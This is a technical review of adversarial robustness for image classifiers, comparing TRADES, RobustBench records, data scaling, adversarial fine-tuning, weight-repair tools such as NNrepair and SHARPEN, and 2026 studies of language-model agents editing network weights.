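TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits the loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the class probabilities for the altered image have moved from those for the unaltered one. This term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any change in the probabilities, whether or not the original answer was right. The constant β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy on unaltered images.

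Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 2 the total loss is about 0.56, and with β = 5 it is about 1.24, nearly all of it from the divergence term. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses only the loss on the altered image, which is −log 0.6, or about 0.51.

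The effect of β depends on the network. A larger β should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but it lowered both in one test on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising β from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.22% to 70.69%. The best value was 3, whereas earlier work had found 5 to be best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that most robustness researchers use.

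*Auto-ART* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues which found that TRADES masks gradients under some settings. A PGD score alone is therefore not enough to establish robustness, even for a model trained with TRADES.

Part of TRADES's early advantage over PGD training may have come from overfitting in the PGD-trained model. In RobustBench, the original TRADES model has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points above the original model by Mądry and colleagues. A model from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reaches 53.42% with PGD training and early stopping, although its network is twice as wide as the TRADES model's.

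### The best scores on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Most of the figures below come from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. All use an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or very close to it. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic version.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
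| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| With 50 million generated images (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these models held first place. A version with a component added after training scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* treats that version as the most robust. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack suited to the added component reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

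Wu and colleagues report a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 74.97%, for a large vision transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy. The claim is credible but less well supported than the RobustBench entries, because they ran the test themselves and the model isn't in the April ranking.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, without adversarial training. Its classifier is randomised, and its designers attacked it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs. RobustBench doesn't rank randomised classifiers, so until others have attacked the model, 76.63% shouldn't replace the established record.

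A small network is better compared with retrained networks of similar size, because the records come from networks with hundreds of millions of weights. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, at 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% under AutoAttack. It was trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training. With 100 million generated images, the same type of network reaches 58.50% in RobustBench. A repair that takes a small CIFAR-10 classifier from zero to 30% under AutoAttack therefore reaches about three-fifths of the accuracy achieved with AWP, and less than half of the 2024 record.

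*VanillaBench* measured the clean accuracy lost through retraining by comparing 96 of the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench with ordinary counterparts. The average loss was 7.59 percentage points, but for more than half of the models the comparison had to use the published accuracy of a related design. For the 41 exact matches, the average loss was 7.92 points, ranging from 2.18 to 15.76. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the average loss over all matched models was only 3.50 points. A repair with a drawdown of two points thus compares well with typical retraining, if its robust accuracy is anywhere near as high.

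On MNIST, where the evidence is older, the network by Mądry and colleagues had 89.3% accuracy under PGD, and the best model in the 2020 AutoAttack tests had about 94%. A retrained network should therefore reach roughly 90% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and near 99% on clean images.

These high figures are weak evidence of a method's value on other data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) made an ordinary MNIST network about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network by rounding every pixel to black or white before classification. Because nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, a change of 0.3 alters at most 6% of the rounded pixels. No such shortcut exists for colour photographs. Robustness to one type of attack on MNIST also doesn't necessarily extend to others. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018)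 found that the adversarially trained model is less robust to L0 attacks than an ordinary one.

### Where the gains came from

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 percentage points between the original model by Mądry and colleagues and the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The basic method changed little, but researchers used larger networks and trained them for longer and, above all, on far more images.

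The extra images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Wu and colleagues measured their effect by varying the share of generated images in training while keeping the network and the number of epochs fixed. They used a PGD attack of 40 steps for this comparison, so the robust figures are somewhat higher than AutoAttack would give:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
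|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The vision transformer's robust accuracy rose by almost 17 points and its clean accuracy by 17. Other networks probably gain less, because vision transformers overfit easily on small datasets. A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of original and generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues got a similar result with a WideResNet, which reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after training only on generated images.

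Model size and training time contributed less, at least once the data were plentiful. In tests by Wu and colleagues, replacing the medium-sized transformer with a large one raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, and training the medium one for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised it to 72.52%. The large network reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. At the speed they report, with 50,000 images per epoch, that run takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips.

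Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted formulas to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. With good data, the most compute-efficient way to lower the loss is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for their data. With the same training compute as the 2023 record, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

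The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which their best model failed under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions, and by the team's criteria 727 no longer showed the labelled object recognisably. Some of these were ambiguous, and others looked to most of the human viewers like the wrong class the model had chosen. If people can classify all the images the model got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

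The figure for human vision rests on only three viewers, all from the research team, and the two estimates may agree partly by luck. Still, a budget of 8/255 apparently allows some changes that alter what the picture shows, so 100% is the wrong target. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Scaling alone is not a practical way to close the remaining gap to human performance, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

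### Why robustness is costly

Robust classifiers may need more data than ordinary ones. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple case in which the images of each class form a round cloud of points in d dimensions. For suitable distances between the clouds, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but under an L-infinity attack with a fixed budget, the number of examples that any learning method needs grows roughly with √d. For MNIST √d is 28, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 55, but the theorem gives a rate of growth, not the number of images needed for real data. They also analyse data with two-valued pixels, where rounding the input removes the need for extra data, which fits the success of rounding on MNIST.

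The later records support this explanation. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) showed that images without labels can supply most of what is missing, and its model reaches 59.53% in RobustBench. The newest records complicate the explanation, because they rely on images generated by diffusion models that learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the gain can't come from new photographs. Presumably the diffusion models extract information from the original images that adversarial training alone doesn't use.

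Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse, and that ordinary training uses these patterns because they raise accuracy. To test this, they changed each training image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to another class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It classified unaltered test images far better than chance, even though nearly all its training labels looked wrong to a human. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the labelled classes.

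If this is right, a robust classifier has to give up useful information, and a repair can't simply remove a defect. Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A network trained on these, with the same kind of wrong labels, learned nothing useful about real images. Fragile but predictive patterns therefore explain some adversarial examples but not all. Under the superposition hypothesis, the rest, or perhaps most adversarial examples, come from interference inside the network, which a repair could in principle reduce without losing information.

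Tsipras and colleagues (2018) went furthest, proving in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two aims can be incompatible. Their example has one strong feature that agrees with the label in, say, 95% of cases, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 784 weak features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 and an average shift of 0.107 towards the correct label. Each alone is barely better than chance at predicting the label, but their average identifies it in 99.9% of cases. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.214 can reverse every shift, so that the average indicates the wrong label in 99.9% of cases.

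A classifier with a clean error rate of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, the limit is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More data cannot remove this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because it is a property of the distribution.

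Real images may not resemble this example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets. The distances were more than twice the usual budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images exists in principle. In the mixing experiment by Wu and colleagues, better data raised both accuracies together, which is also evidence against a strict conflict. However, the ambiguous pictures found by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that a change within the 8/255 budget can move some images across a class border, even if no two images of different classes in the dataset are that close. A small part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 may therefore be unavoidable, but a shortage of data and imperfect training seem to explain more of it.

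### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning takes an ordinarily trained classifier and continues with adversarial training for a few epochs. It falls between retraining and post-hoc repair because it starts from the existing weights but may change all of them and requires training data.

Jeddi and colleagues (2020) proposed a simple version in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*. They start with an ordinary model and run PGD training for about ten epochs. The learning rate starts low so that the first updates don't destroy what the model has learned, then rises, and then falls quickly before robust overfitting sets in. They report robustness and clean accuracy at least as good as those of full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an eighth to a tenth of the computation. If each PGD step takes nine times the computation of an ordinary step, ten epochs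 take as much as about 90 ordinary ones, which may approach the computation used for the original training.

The comparison was with the adversarial training of 2020, before generated data became common, and the model isn't in the RobustBench ranking. Two entries in that ranking did use adversarial fine-tuning. A WideResNet-28-10 from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) has 87.11% clean and 54.92% robust accuracy, and an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks from *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020) has 86.04% and 51.56%. Both began with adversarial training on another dataset or task, so their results don't measure how robust an ordinary model can become after a few epochs of fine-tuning. They do make it plausible that fine-tuning can reach robust accuracy in the low fifties on CIFAR-10, about 20 points below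 today's best retrained models.

Ordinary fine-tuning may later undo the gain in robustness, because its loss doesn't measure robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust network kept much of its robustness on a new task if they retrained only the last layer, and lost more as they retrained additional layers. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) uses clean images to fine-tune only the part of an adversarially trained network that matters least for robustness. It reports about 1.5 points more accuracy on clean images with no loss of robustness.

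The tests by John and Behmanush can't show whether later fine-tuning reduces the robustness gained in training, because the networks they fine-tuned had none to begin with. After any later fine-tuning of all the weights, the safest course is to treat the model as new and attack it again.

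## Changing selected weights

The methods in this section change only selected weights, in some cases a few dozen, whereas adversarial fine-tuning may change every weight and needs many training images. Most of these methods calculate or search for the new values instead of training. Each has to find the weights that contribute to the mistakes, then find values that correct those mistakes without causing others. Some designers report large gains on adversarial examples, but they measured these gains on recorded examples, not with a new attack on the repaired network.

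### How NNrepair finds and changes weights

NNrepair, a tool by Usman and colleagues, adapts an approach used to repair ordinary software. It first locates the likely faults, then uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a list of conditions. To keep the calculation manageable, it changes weights in only one layer. For the last layer, the condition is simply that the correct class must have the highest score. Neurons in an intermediate layer have no correct values, so NNrepair uses activation patterns instead.

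An activation pattern specifies which neurons in a layer are on (output above zero) and which are off, though it may leave some neurons out. NNrepair runs many images through the network and trains a decision tree to find patterns that occur when the network recognises a class correctly. For the digit 3, for example, the pattern might be that neuron 7 is off and neuron 12 is on. For each class, the tool keeps the pattern that the most images share. In the experiments, these patterns covered on average between 1,013 and 2,502 of about 6,000 images per class. Many correctly classified images therefore don't match the pattern, and a match makes the correct label likely but not certain.

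The repair of an intermediate layer proceeds as follows:

1. NNrepair takes the misclassified images of one class and compares their neurons with the pattern for that class. The neurons whose state differs are the suspects. The experiments produced between one and ten of them.
2. It scores every connection that leads into a suspect neuron and selects the top 10%.
3. It adds an unknown change δ to each selected weight and runs misclassified and correctly classified images through the network. The earlier layers don't change, so the sum in each suspect neuron is a known number plus known multiples of the unknown changes.
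4. It requires the suspect neurons to match the pattern for all these images and passes the conditions to a solver called Z3.
5. It adds the solver's values to the weights.

The score in the second step is

score(i) = average of |Nᵢ · wᵢ| over misclassified images − average of |Nᵢ · wᵢ| over correctly classified images

where Nᵢ is the output of the neuron at the start of the connection and wᵢ is the weight. A high score means that the connection has a larger influence when the network makes a mistake than when it is right.

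Usman and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a toy network in which two neurons, A and B, feed a neuron C through weights of 2 and −1.5. For the misclassified input [1.5, 2.0], A outputs 2.5 and B outputs 2.75. The sum in C is 2 · 2.5 − 1.5 · 2.75 = 0.875, so C is on, although it is off in the pattern for the correct class. The connection from B has a score of 2.81 and the one from A a score of 2.0, so the tool selects the connection from B. The solver then needs a δ for which

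5 + (−1.5 + δ) · 2.75 ≤ 0

Any δ below about −0.32 satisfies this condition, and the solver returns −0.4. The weight becomes −1.9, the sum in C falls to −0.225, and the network gives the correct class. Its answers for the four inputs it already classified correctly stay the same.

In the last layer, the suspect neuron is the one that computes the score of the correct class. The conditions require this score to exceed all others for every image in the calculation. Usman and colleagues used five misclassified and five correctly classified images per class and let the solver change five weights per class. They report that with larger numbers, the conditions often had no solution.

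#### One expert per class

Solving the conditions for all ten classes at once would be very difficult, so NNrepair produces a separate repaired network, called an expert, for each class. The expert for the digit 4 recognises more 4s than the original network does, but it may also misclassify other digits as 4s. When the tool combines the experts, it therefore counts an expert's prediction only if it is that expert's own class. If only the expert for 4 predicts its own class, the answer is 4. If no expert does, the tool uses the original network's prediction.

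The experts for two classes, such as 4 and 9, may both claim an image. Usman and colleagues tested three rules for settling such conflicts. The "naive" rule returns the original network's answer, the "confidence" rule picks the expert with the higher score for its own class, and the "voting" rule picks the class that more of the other experts support. The tool can also merge the experts into one network in advance. In an intermediate layer, it averages their changes to each weight. In the last layer, it can apply all the changes together because the experts change different weights. An optional filter removes experts that do worse than the original network on a measure combining missed images and false claims.

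Merging adds no computing time when the network classifies an image. In a test on one MNIST network, when the repair changed an intermediate layer, running all ten experts separately took 7.8 times as long as running the original network. When the repair changed the last layer, it took only 4% longer. Preparing the conditions for each expert took 15 to 60 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, and Z3 solved them within a minute.

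### What NNrepair's results measure

To test NNrepair on adversarial examples, Usman and colleagues applied FGSM with a budget of 0.05 to the training and test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used altered training images for the repair and altered test images for the evaluation. The table shows the best result for each type of repair, in percentage points:

| Network | Repaired layer | Altered test images | Unaltered test images |
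|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Last | +10.40 | −3.14 |
| MNIST | Intermediate | +3.87 | −4.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Intermediate | +0.34 | −0.07 |

The best MNIST repair raised accuracy on altered versions of the 10,000 test images from 28.37% to 38.77% and lowered accuracy on the originals from 97.87% to 94.73%. This is a considerable effect for a repair that changed at most 50 weights. However, Usman and colleagues chose this repair from up to 32 combinations of settings by its result on the test images, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The gains on CIFAR-10 were small. The paper's main results give 0.34 points as the best, although its appendix lists 1.80 points for one intermediate-layer setting.

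Usman and colleagues measured these gains on recorded adversarial examples, made with the original network's gradients, and describe no new attack on the repaired network. They kept the test images out of the repair, so the result does show that the correction carries over to other digits altered in the same way. But an attacker would compute new gradients from the repaired weights, and FGSM is the weakest of the standard attacks. The repaired network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 is therefore at most 38.77% and could be far lower. That budget is also only a sixth of the usual 0.3 for MNIST.

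Usman and colleagues write that the gains in the adversarial setting are not very significant for larger models, that their method gives no formal guarantee, and that they can't claim to cover all attacks.

NNrepair did much better against a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Here, a white square in the corner of an image made an MNIST network classify the image as a 7. The last-layer repair raised accuracy on such images from 10.38% to 55.94%. Recorded images are a reasonable test of this repair because the network learned to react to one particular square, which stays the same after the repair. By contrast, an attacker who looks for adversarial examples can choose a different change for every image and every version of the network.

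### Two repairs that pass the same test

A small linear classifier shows how a repair can succeed on a recorded example and still make the classifier easier to fool. The classifier has one strong feature with the value 1 and twenty weak features, each with the value 0.1. All weights are 1, so the score is 1 + 20 · 0.1 = 3. A positive score is correct.

The weights' absolute values sum to 21, so an attacker who may change each feature by up to ε can reduce the score by up to 21ε, as in the linear attack described earlier. The smallest successful change per feature is therefore 3/21 = 0.143. With ε = 0.25, the strong feature falls to 0.75, each weak feature to −0.15, and the score to −2.25. This point is the recorded adversarial example.

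One possible repair changes the weight of a single weak feature from 1 to −14.1. That feature is −0.15 in the recorded example, so it now contributes +2.115, and the total score rises to 0.015. Another repair raises the weight of the strong feature from 1 to 4.1, which gives the recorded example a score of 0.075. Both repairs correct the example, and both keep the original point correct:

| | Before repair | Weak feature's weight −14.1 | Strong feature's weight 4.1 |
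|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the original point | 3 | 1.49 | 6.1 |
| Score of the recorded example | −2.25 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 21 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| Smallest successful change | 0.143 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Score after a new attack with ε = 0.25 | −2.25 | −7.035 | 0.075 |

The new weight on the weak feature reduces the smallest successful change to less than a third of its former size. An attacker now only has to raise that feature instead of lowering it, and the large weight multiplies every increase by 14.1. The new weight on the strong feature raises the smallest successful change above 0.25, so no attack within the budget can succeed. This second repair doesn't change the sign of any weight, so the recorded example is still the worst permitted point, and testing on it happens to give the right answer. The results on the recorded example alone don't distinguish the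 helpful repair from the harmful one.

NNrepair's method of choosing weights would favour the harmful repair here. The strong feature scores 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and each weak feature scores 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the weak features rank higher. If the tool could change only one weight, it would choose a weak feature's, and any new value between −29 and −14 would satisfy the conditions for both points but make the classifier less robust. A solver that searched all the weights for the smallest change would do better, since the strong feature's weight has to rise by only a little over 3, whereas a weak feature's weight has to fall by more than 15.

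A real network has many more weights than the example, and its features depend on the pixels in complicated ways, so the example doesn't prove that NNrepair made the MNIST network less robust. But even if NNrepair had done so, the published test could still have shown a gain.

### Requiring the same label throughout a neighbourhood

A more demanding repair sets conditions for every permitted change instead of a list of images. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, look for new weights ŵ that satisfy

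∃ŵ such that F(x₀ + δ) = F(x₀) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here F is the repaired classifier with weights ŵ, x₀ is an input and δ is a change to that input. A classifier that gives every image the same label would satisfy this condition, so Cohen and Stricman also try to keep the repaired network as similar as possible to the original. For the linear classifier above, the label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood if the score is more than 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The repair of the strong feature passes this test, with a score of 6.1 against a threshold of 6.025, but the repair of the weak feature fails it, with a score of 1.49 against a threshold of 8.525.

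Cohen and Stricman use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logical conditions that involve arithmetic. Suppose the solver must find x and y such that y > 3x and at least one of x ≥ 1.5 and y ≥ 1.5 holds. It first treats each inequality as a statement that can be true or false, and might set both y > 3x and x ≥ 1.5 to true. A separate routine then checks whether any numbers satisfy this choice. Together, the two inequalities require y to be above 4.5, so x = 1.5 and y = 5 is a solution. If no numbers worked, the solver would try another combination of true and false.

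Z3 is an SMT solver too, but NNrepair gives it a much easier problem. In NNrepair, the images are fixed and only the weight changes are unknown, so all the conditions are linear. Cohen and Stricman treat both the weights and the pixels as unknown, so their conditions include products of unknowns. The running time of the main algorithm for such problems can grow double-exponentially with the number of variables. For example, the double exponential 2 to the power of 2ⁿ rises from 256 for n = 3 to more than four billion for n = 5.

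The method therefore works only for networks with up to a few hundred parameters, but the CIFAR-10 network that Usman and colleagues repaired has 890,000. Even the last layer of an MNIST network has 1,280 weights if it takes 128 inputs and separates ten classes. Cohen and Stricman report that their repaired networks satisfy the robustness condition with only a mild loss of similarity to the originals. This proof is stronger evidence than any attack can provide within the neighbourhoods that the formula covers, but it does not cover other images. Other provable methods, described in the next section, handle larger networks by restricting the form of the repair or the region.

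### Searching for new values

Search methods try many values for the weights, measure how well each version of the network performs, and concentrate on the most promising ones. They don't need a formula for the whole network, so they can work on networks too large for an exact solver, but they give no guarantee.

Arachne applies this idea to weights connected to the last layer. Usman and colleagues describe its search as particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidate solutions and repeatedly moves each one towards the best values that it and the group have found. They say Arachne's designers demonstrated it only for improving accuracy on a particular class. Its results are therefore not evidence of robustness against attack.

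CARE uses the same kind of search but selects neurons by causal attribution. This generally means setting a neuron's output to different values and measuring how much the network's answer changes. Doing so can distinguish neurons that influence a mistake from those that are merely active during it.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, the newest method of this type. SHARPEN selects neurons by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the participants. Suppose neuron A alone adds 2 to a wrong class's score, neuron B alone adds 1, and both together add 5. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 5. Calculating exact values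 for a whole network would take far too long, so SHARPEN approximates them with Deep SHAP, which needs only one backward pass.

SHARPEN first looks for the layers whose contributions differ most between normal and faulty behaviour, and then for the neurons within those layers that differ most. It adjusts their weights with an algorithm called CMA-ES:

1. CMA-ES draws a group of candidate changes at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on no change.
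2. It measures each candidate by how often the attack still succeeds, how much clean accuracy the network loses, how far the neurons' outputs are from their normal values, and how large the change is.
3. It shifts the distribution towards the better candidates and learns which weights should change together.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a fixed number of evaluations, and the best candidate becomes the repair.

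Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN, CARE and other methods on a CIFAR-10 network and on a network for German traffic signs (GTSRB). They used FGSM examples meant to make the networks answer "airplane" or "speed limit 20". The attack success rate before the repair was 80% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on the traffic signs. The paper reports changes relative to these starting values, from which the remaining success rates follow:

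| Method | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB | Change in clean accuracy, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | 4.0% | −0.66% | 0.1% | −0.37% |
| CARE | 7.9% | −2.05% | 2.7% | −2.04% |
| PIAT | 14.1% | 0.00% | 18.6% | −3.16% |

These results look much better than NNrepair's, but they also come from recorded examples. Sun and colleagues generated FGSM examples with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, collected the successful ones, and divided them into a repair set and a test set. They don't describe any new attack on the repaired networks. Their measure is also lenient, because it counts an attack as successful only if the network assigns the image to the attacker's target class. If the original network labeled an attacked image of a ship as an airplane and the repaired network labels it as a truck, the attack no longer counts as successful, even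 though the label is still wrong.

In the table, SHARPEN and CARE appear to protect both networks better than PIAT, a form of adversarial training. This result should be read with particular caution because adversarial training is the approach whose gains have held up best under new attacks. SHARPEN fits its changes to adversarial examples from the same collection as the test examples, an advantage it would lose under a new attack, so the table doesn't establish that SHARPEN makes a network more robust than adversarial training does.

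There is better evidence that the choice of neurons matters. When Sun and colleagues let the same algorithm adjust randomly chosen neurons in the CIFAR-10 network, attack success fell by only 0.48% of its starting value. It fell by 0.66% with the neurons SHARPEN had ranked lowest and by 95% with those it had ranked highest. The selection also keeps the search short. In a related test on removing backdoors from CIFAR-10 networks, SHARPEN took about 32 seconds and CARE about 509. However, the attack results only show that SHARPEN finds neurons important for the recorded examples. In the linear classifier, the weak feature was also an effective place to correct the recorded example.

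#### The effect on clean accuracy in an independent test

*AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) ran several repair tools under the same conditions. They included Apricot, which also changes weights directly, but not NNrepair, Arachne or CARE. Apricot trains additional networks on parts of the training data, then moves each weight towards its average in the networks that classify an image correctly and away from its average in those that don't.

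On CIFAR-10, Apricot lowered the accuracy of three networks that had started at 91% to 94% by 0.38 to 3.40 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, where the original networks had an accuracy of 44% to 47%, it raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points. On MNIST, it added 0.06 points to a network that started at 99.45%. Song and colleagues conclude that weaker models are mostly easier to repair. Usman and colleagues likewise found that their repairs improved ordinary accuracy less when the original network was better.

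This is unfavourable for repairs against adversarial examples, which usually start with a network that has high clean accuracy and little robustness. Such a network makes few ordinary mistakes for the repair to correct, while the repair could undo many of its correct answers. Song and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their comparison can't show whether any gain in robustness would make up for the correct answers lost.

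### Edits written by language models

In 2026, researchers began letting language models choose and write the weight changes themselves, a practice called weight-space programming. The language model works as an agent, running tools and using the results to decide what to do next. It learns about the network by reading its weights and by running images through it to observe the outputs (forward passes). It doesn't train the network or compute gradients.

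In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) asked LLM agents to edit a network's weights so that it would move a type of image to another class or stop making a recurring mistake. Each request included five or eight example images with the desired label and 64 reference images whose labels should stay the same. The agent saw only the network's responses to these images, not the images. It could make 20 forward probes, read weights 30 times and make eight edits, and it could undo an edit that didn't work.

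In a preliminary study, the language model Claude Opus made more than 90% of its changes in the last layer. A typical edit selects the features that respond more strongly to the example images than to the reference images, then adds a number β to their weights for the desired class and subtracts β from their weights for the old class. If β is 0.5 and the selected features of an image add up to 3, the edit raises the desired class's score by 1.5 and lowers the old class's score by the same amount. An image that doesn't activate these features keeps its scores.

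The success of these edits depended on how the network had been trained. Ropinski and Kranz developed a training method that rehearses such edits. When the agents corrected confusions between classes in Entity-30, a set of ImageNet photographs, the method raised their net score, which accounts for both success and side effects, from 0.46 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. It doesn't help someone who can't retrain the network. The edits also reduce accuracy. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that edited networks in this benchmark stay three to four points below the unedited ones.

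#### Robustness to noise and low contrast

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest gains in robustness in *WeightCode*, where they had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that inspect a network and calculate new weights for it. For each type of image corruption, Claude received 64 corrupted and 64 clean training examples with labels, and could check eight candidate repairs on separate images. A repair qualified only if the network's number of correct answers on 4,000 clean images fell by no more than 20.

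A program for random noise improved a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 by 32.79 percentage points, a figure that includes any change in clean accuracy. The best of eight fine-tuning methods, given the same examples and checks, gained 22.78 points. On an ImageNet network, two programs for noise gained 10.47 and 17.62 points, compared with 8.67 for the best fine-tuning method. The programs for low contrast gained 16.51 points on the vision transformer, and 8.84 and 14.26 points on the ImageNet network.

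The noise program for the vision transformer works by adding a correction that switches itself on. The transformer represents each patch of an image by a list of numbers z, and the program found that noise shifts these lists in a consistent direction d. It therefore rewrote some little-used neurons to compute

g(z) = GELU(k(dᵀz − t)) − GELU(k(dᵀz − t) − K)

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and dᵀz measures how far the patch has moved in the noise direction. If k is 2, t is 1 and K is 3, and ReLU replaces GELU for simplicity, a patch with dᵀz = 0.5 gives 0, so the network doesn't change it. A patch with dᵀz = 2 gives 2, and one with dᵀz = 5 gives the maximum of 3. The network subtracts the typical noise shift in proportion to the result.

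Li, Cui and colleagues tested this explanation by changing parts of the correction. Its main component switched on for 99.5% of noisy patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing that component cut the total gain from 31.75 to 10.05 points on the images used for this analysis. Forcing all the corrections to stay on lowered clean accuracy by 5.03 points. The improvement therefore comes from a mechanism that detects noise and largely ignores clean images.

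This mechanism suits noise because noise shifts many images in a similar way. An attacker doesn't have to shift images in that direction and could look for changes that keep dᵀz below the threshold. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network may withstand strong random noise and still fail under a much smaller deliberate change.

#### Faults with an exact inverse

Agents have also repaired networks that stopped working properly after someone moved them to a new system. In the study by Li, Cai and colleagues, the faults included input images with inverted colours, weights stored in the wrong order, and object coordinates returned in an unexpected order. The agent had 50 calls for forward passes and, in most tests, didn't know whether the network had a fault.

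The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks, where a repair meant recovering at least 80% of the lost performance, and left all 21 sound networks unchanged. Its repairs succeeded in 115 of 124 cases when its diagnosis was correct and in none of 13 attempts when it was wrong. The agent was less reliable when a fault lowered performance by only a few points or when one fault masked another.

These faults are much easier to undo than adversarial vulnerability. If someone has stored the weights in reverse order, reversing them again restores the original network exactly, but a network that has always been vulnerable has no correct earlier version to restore.

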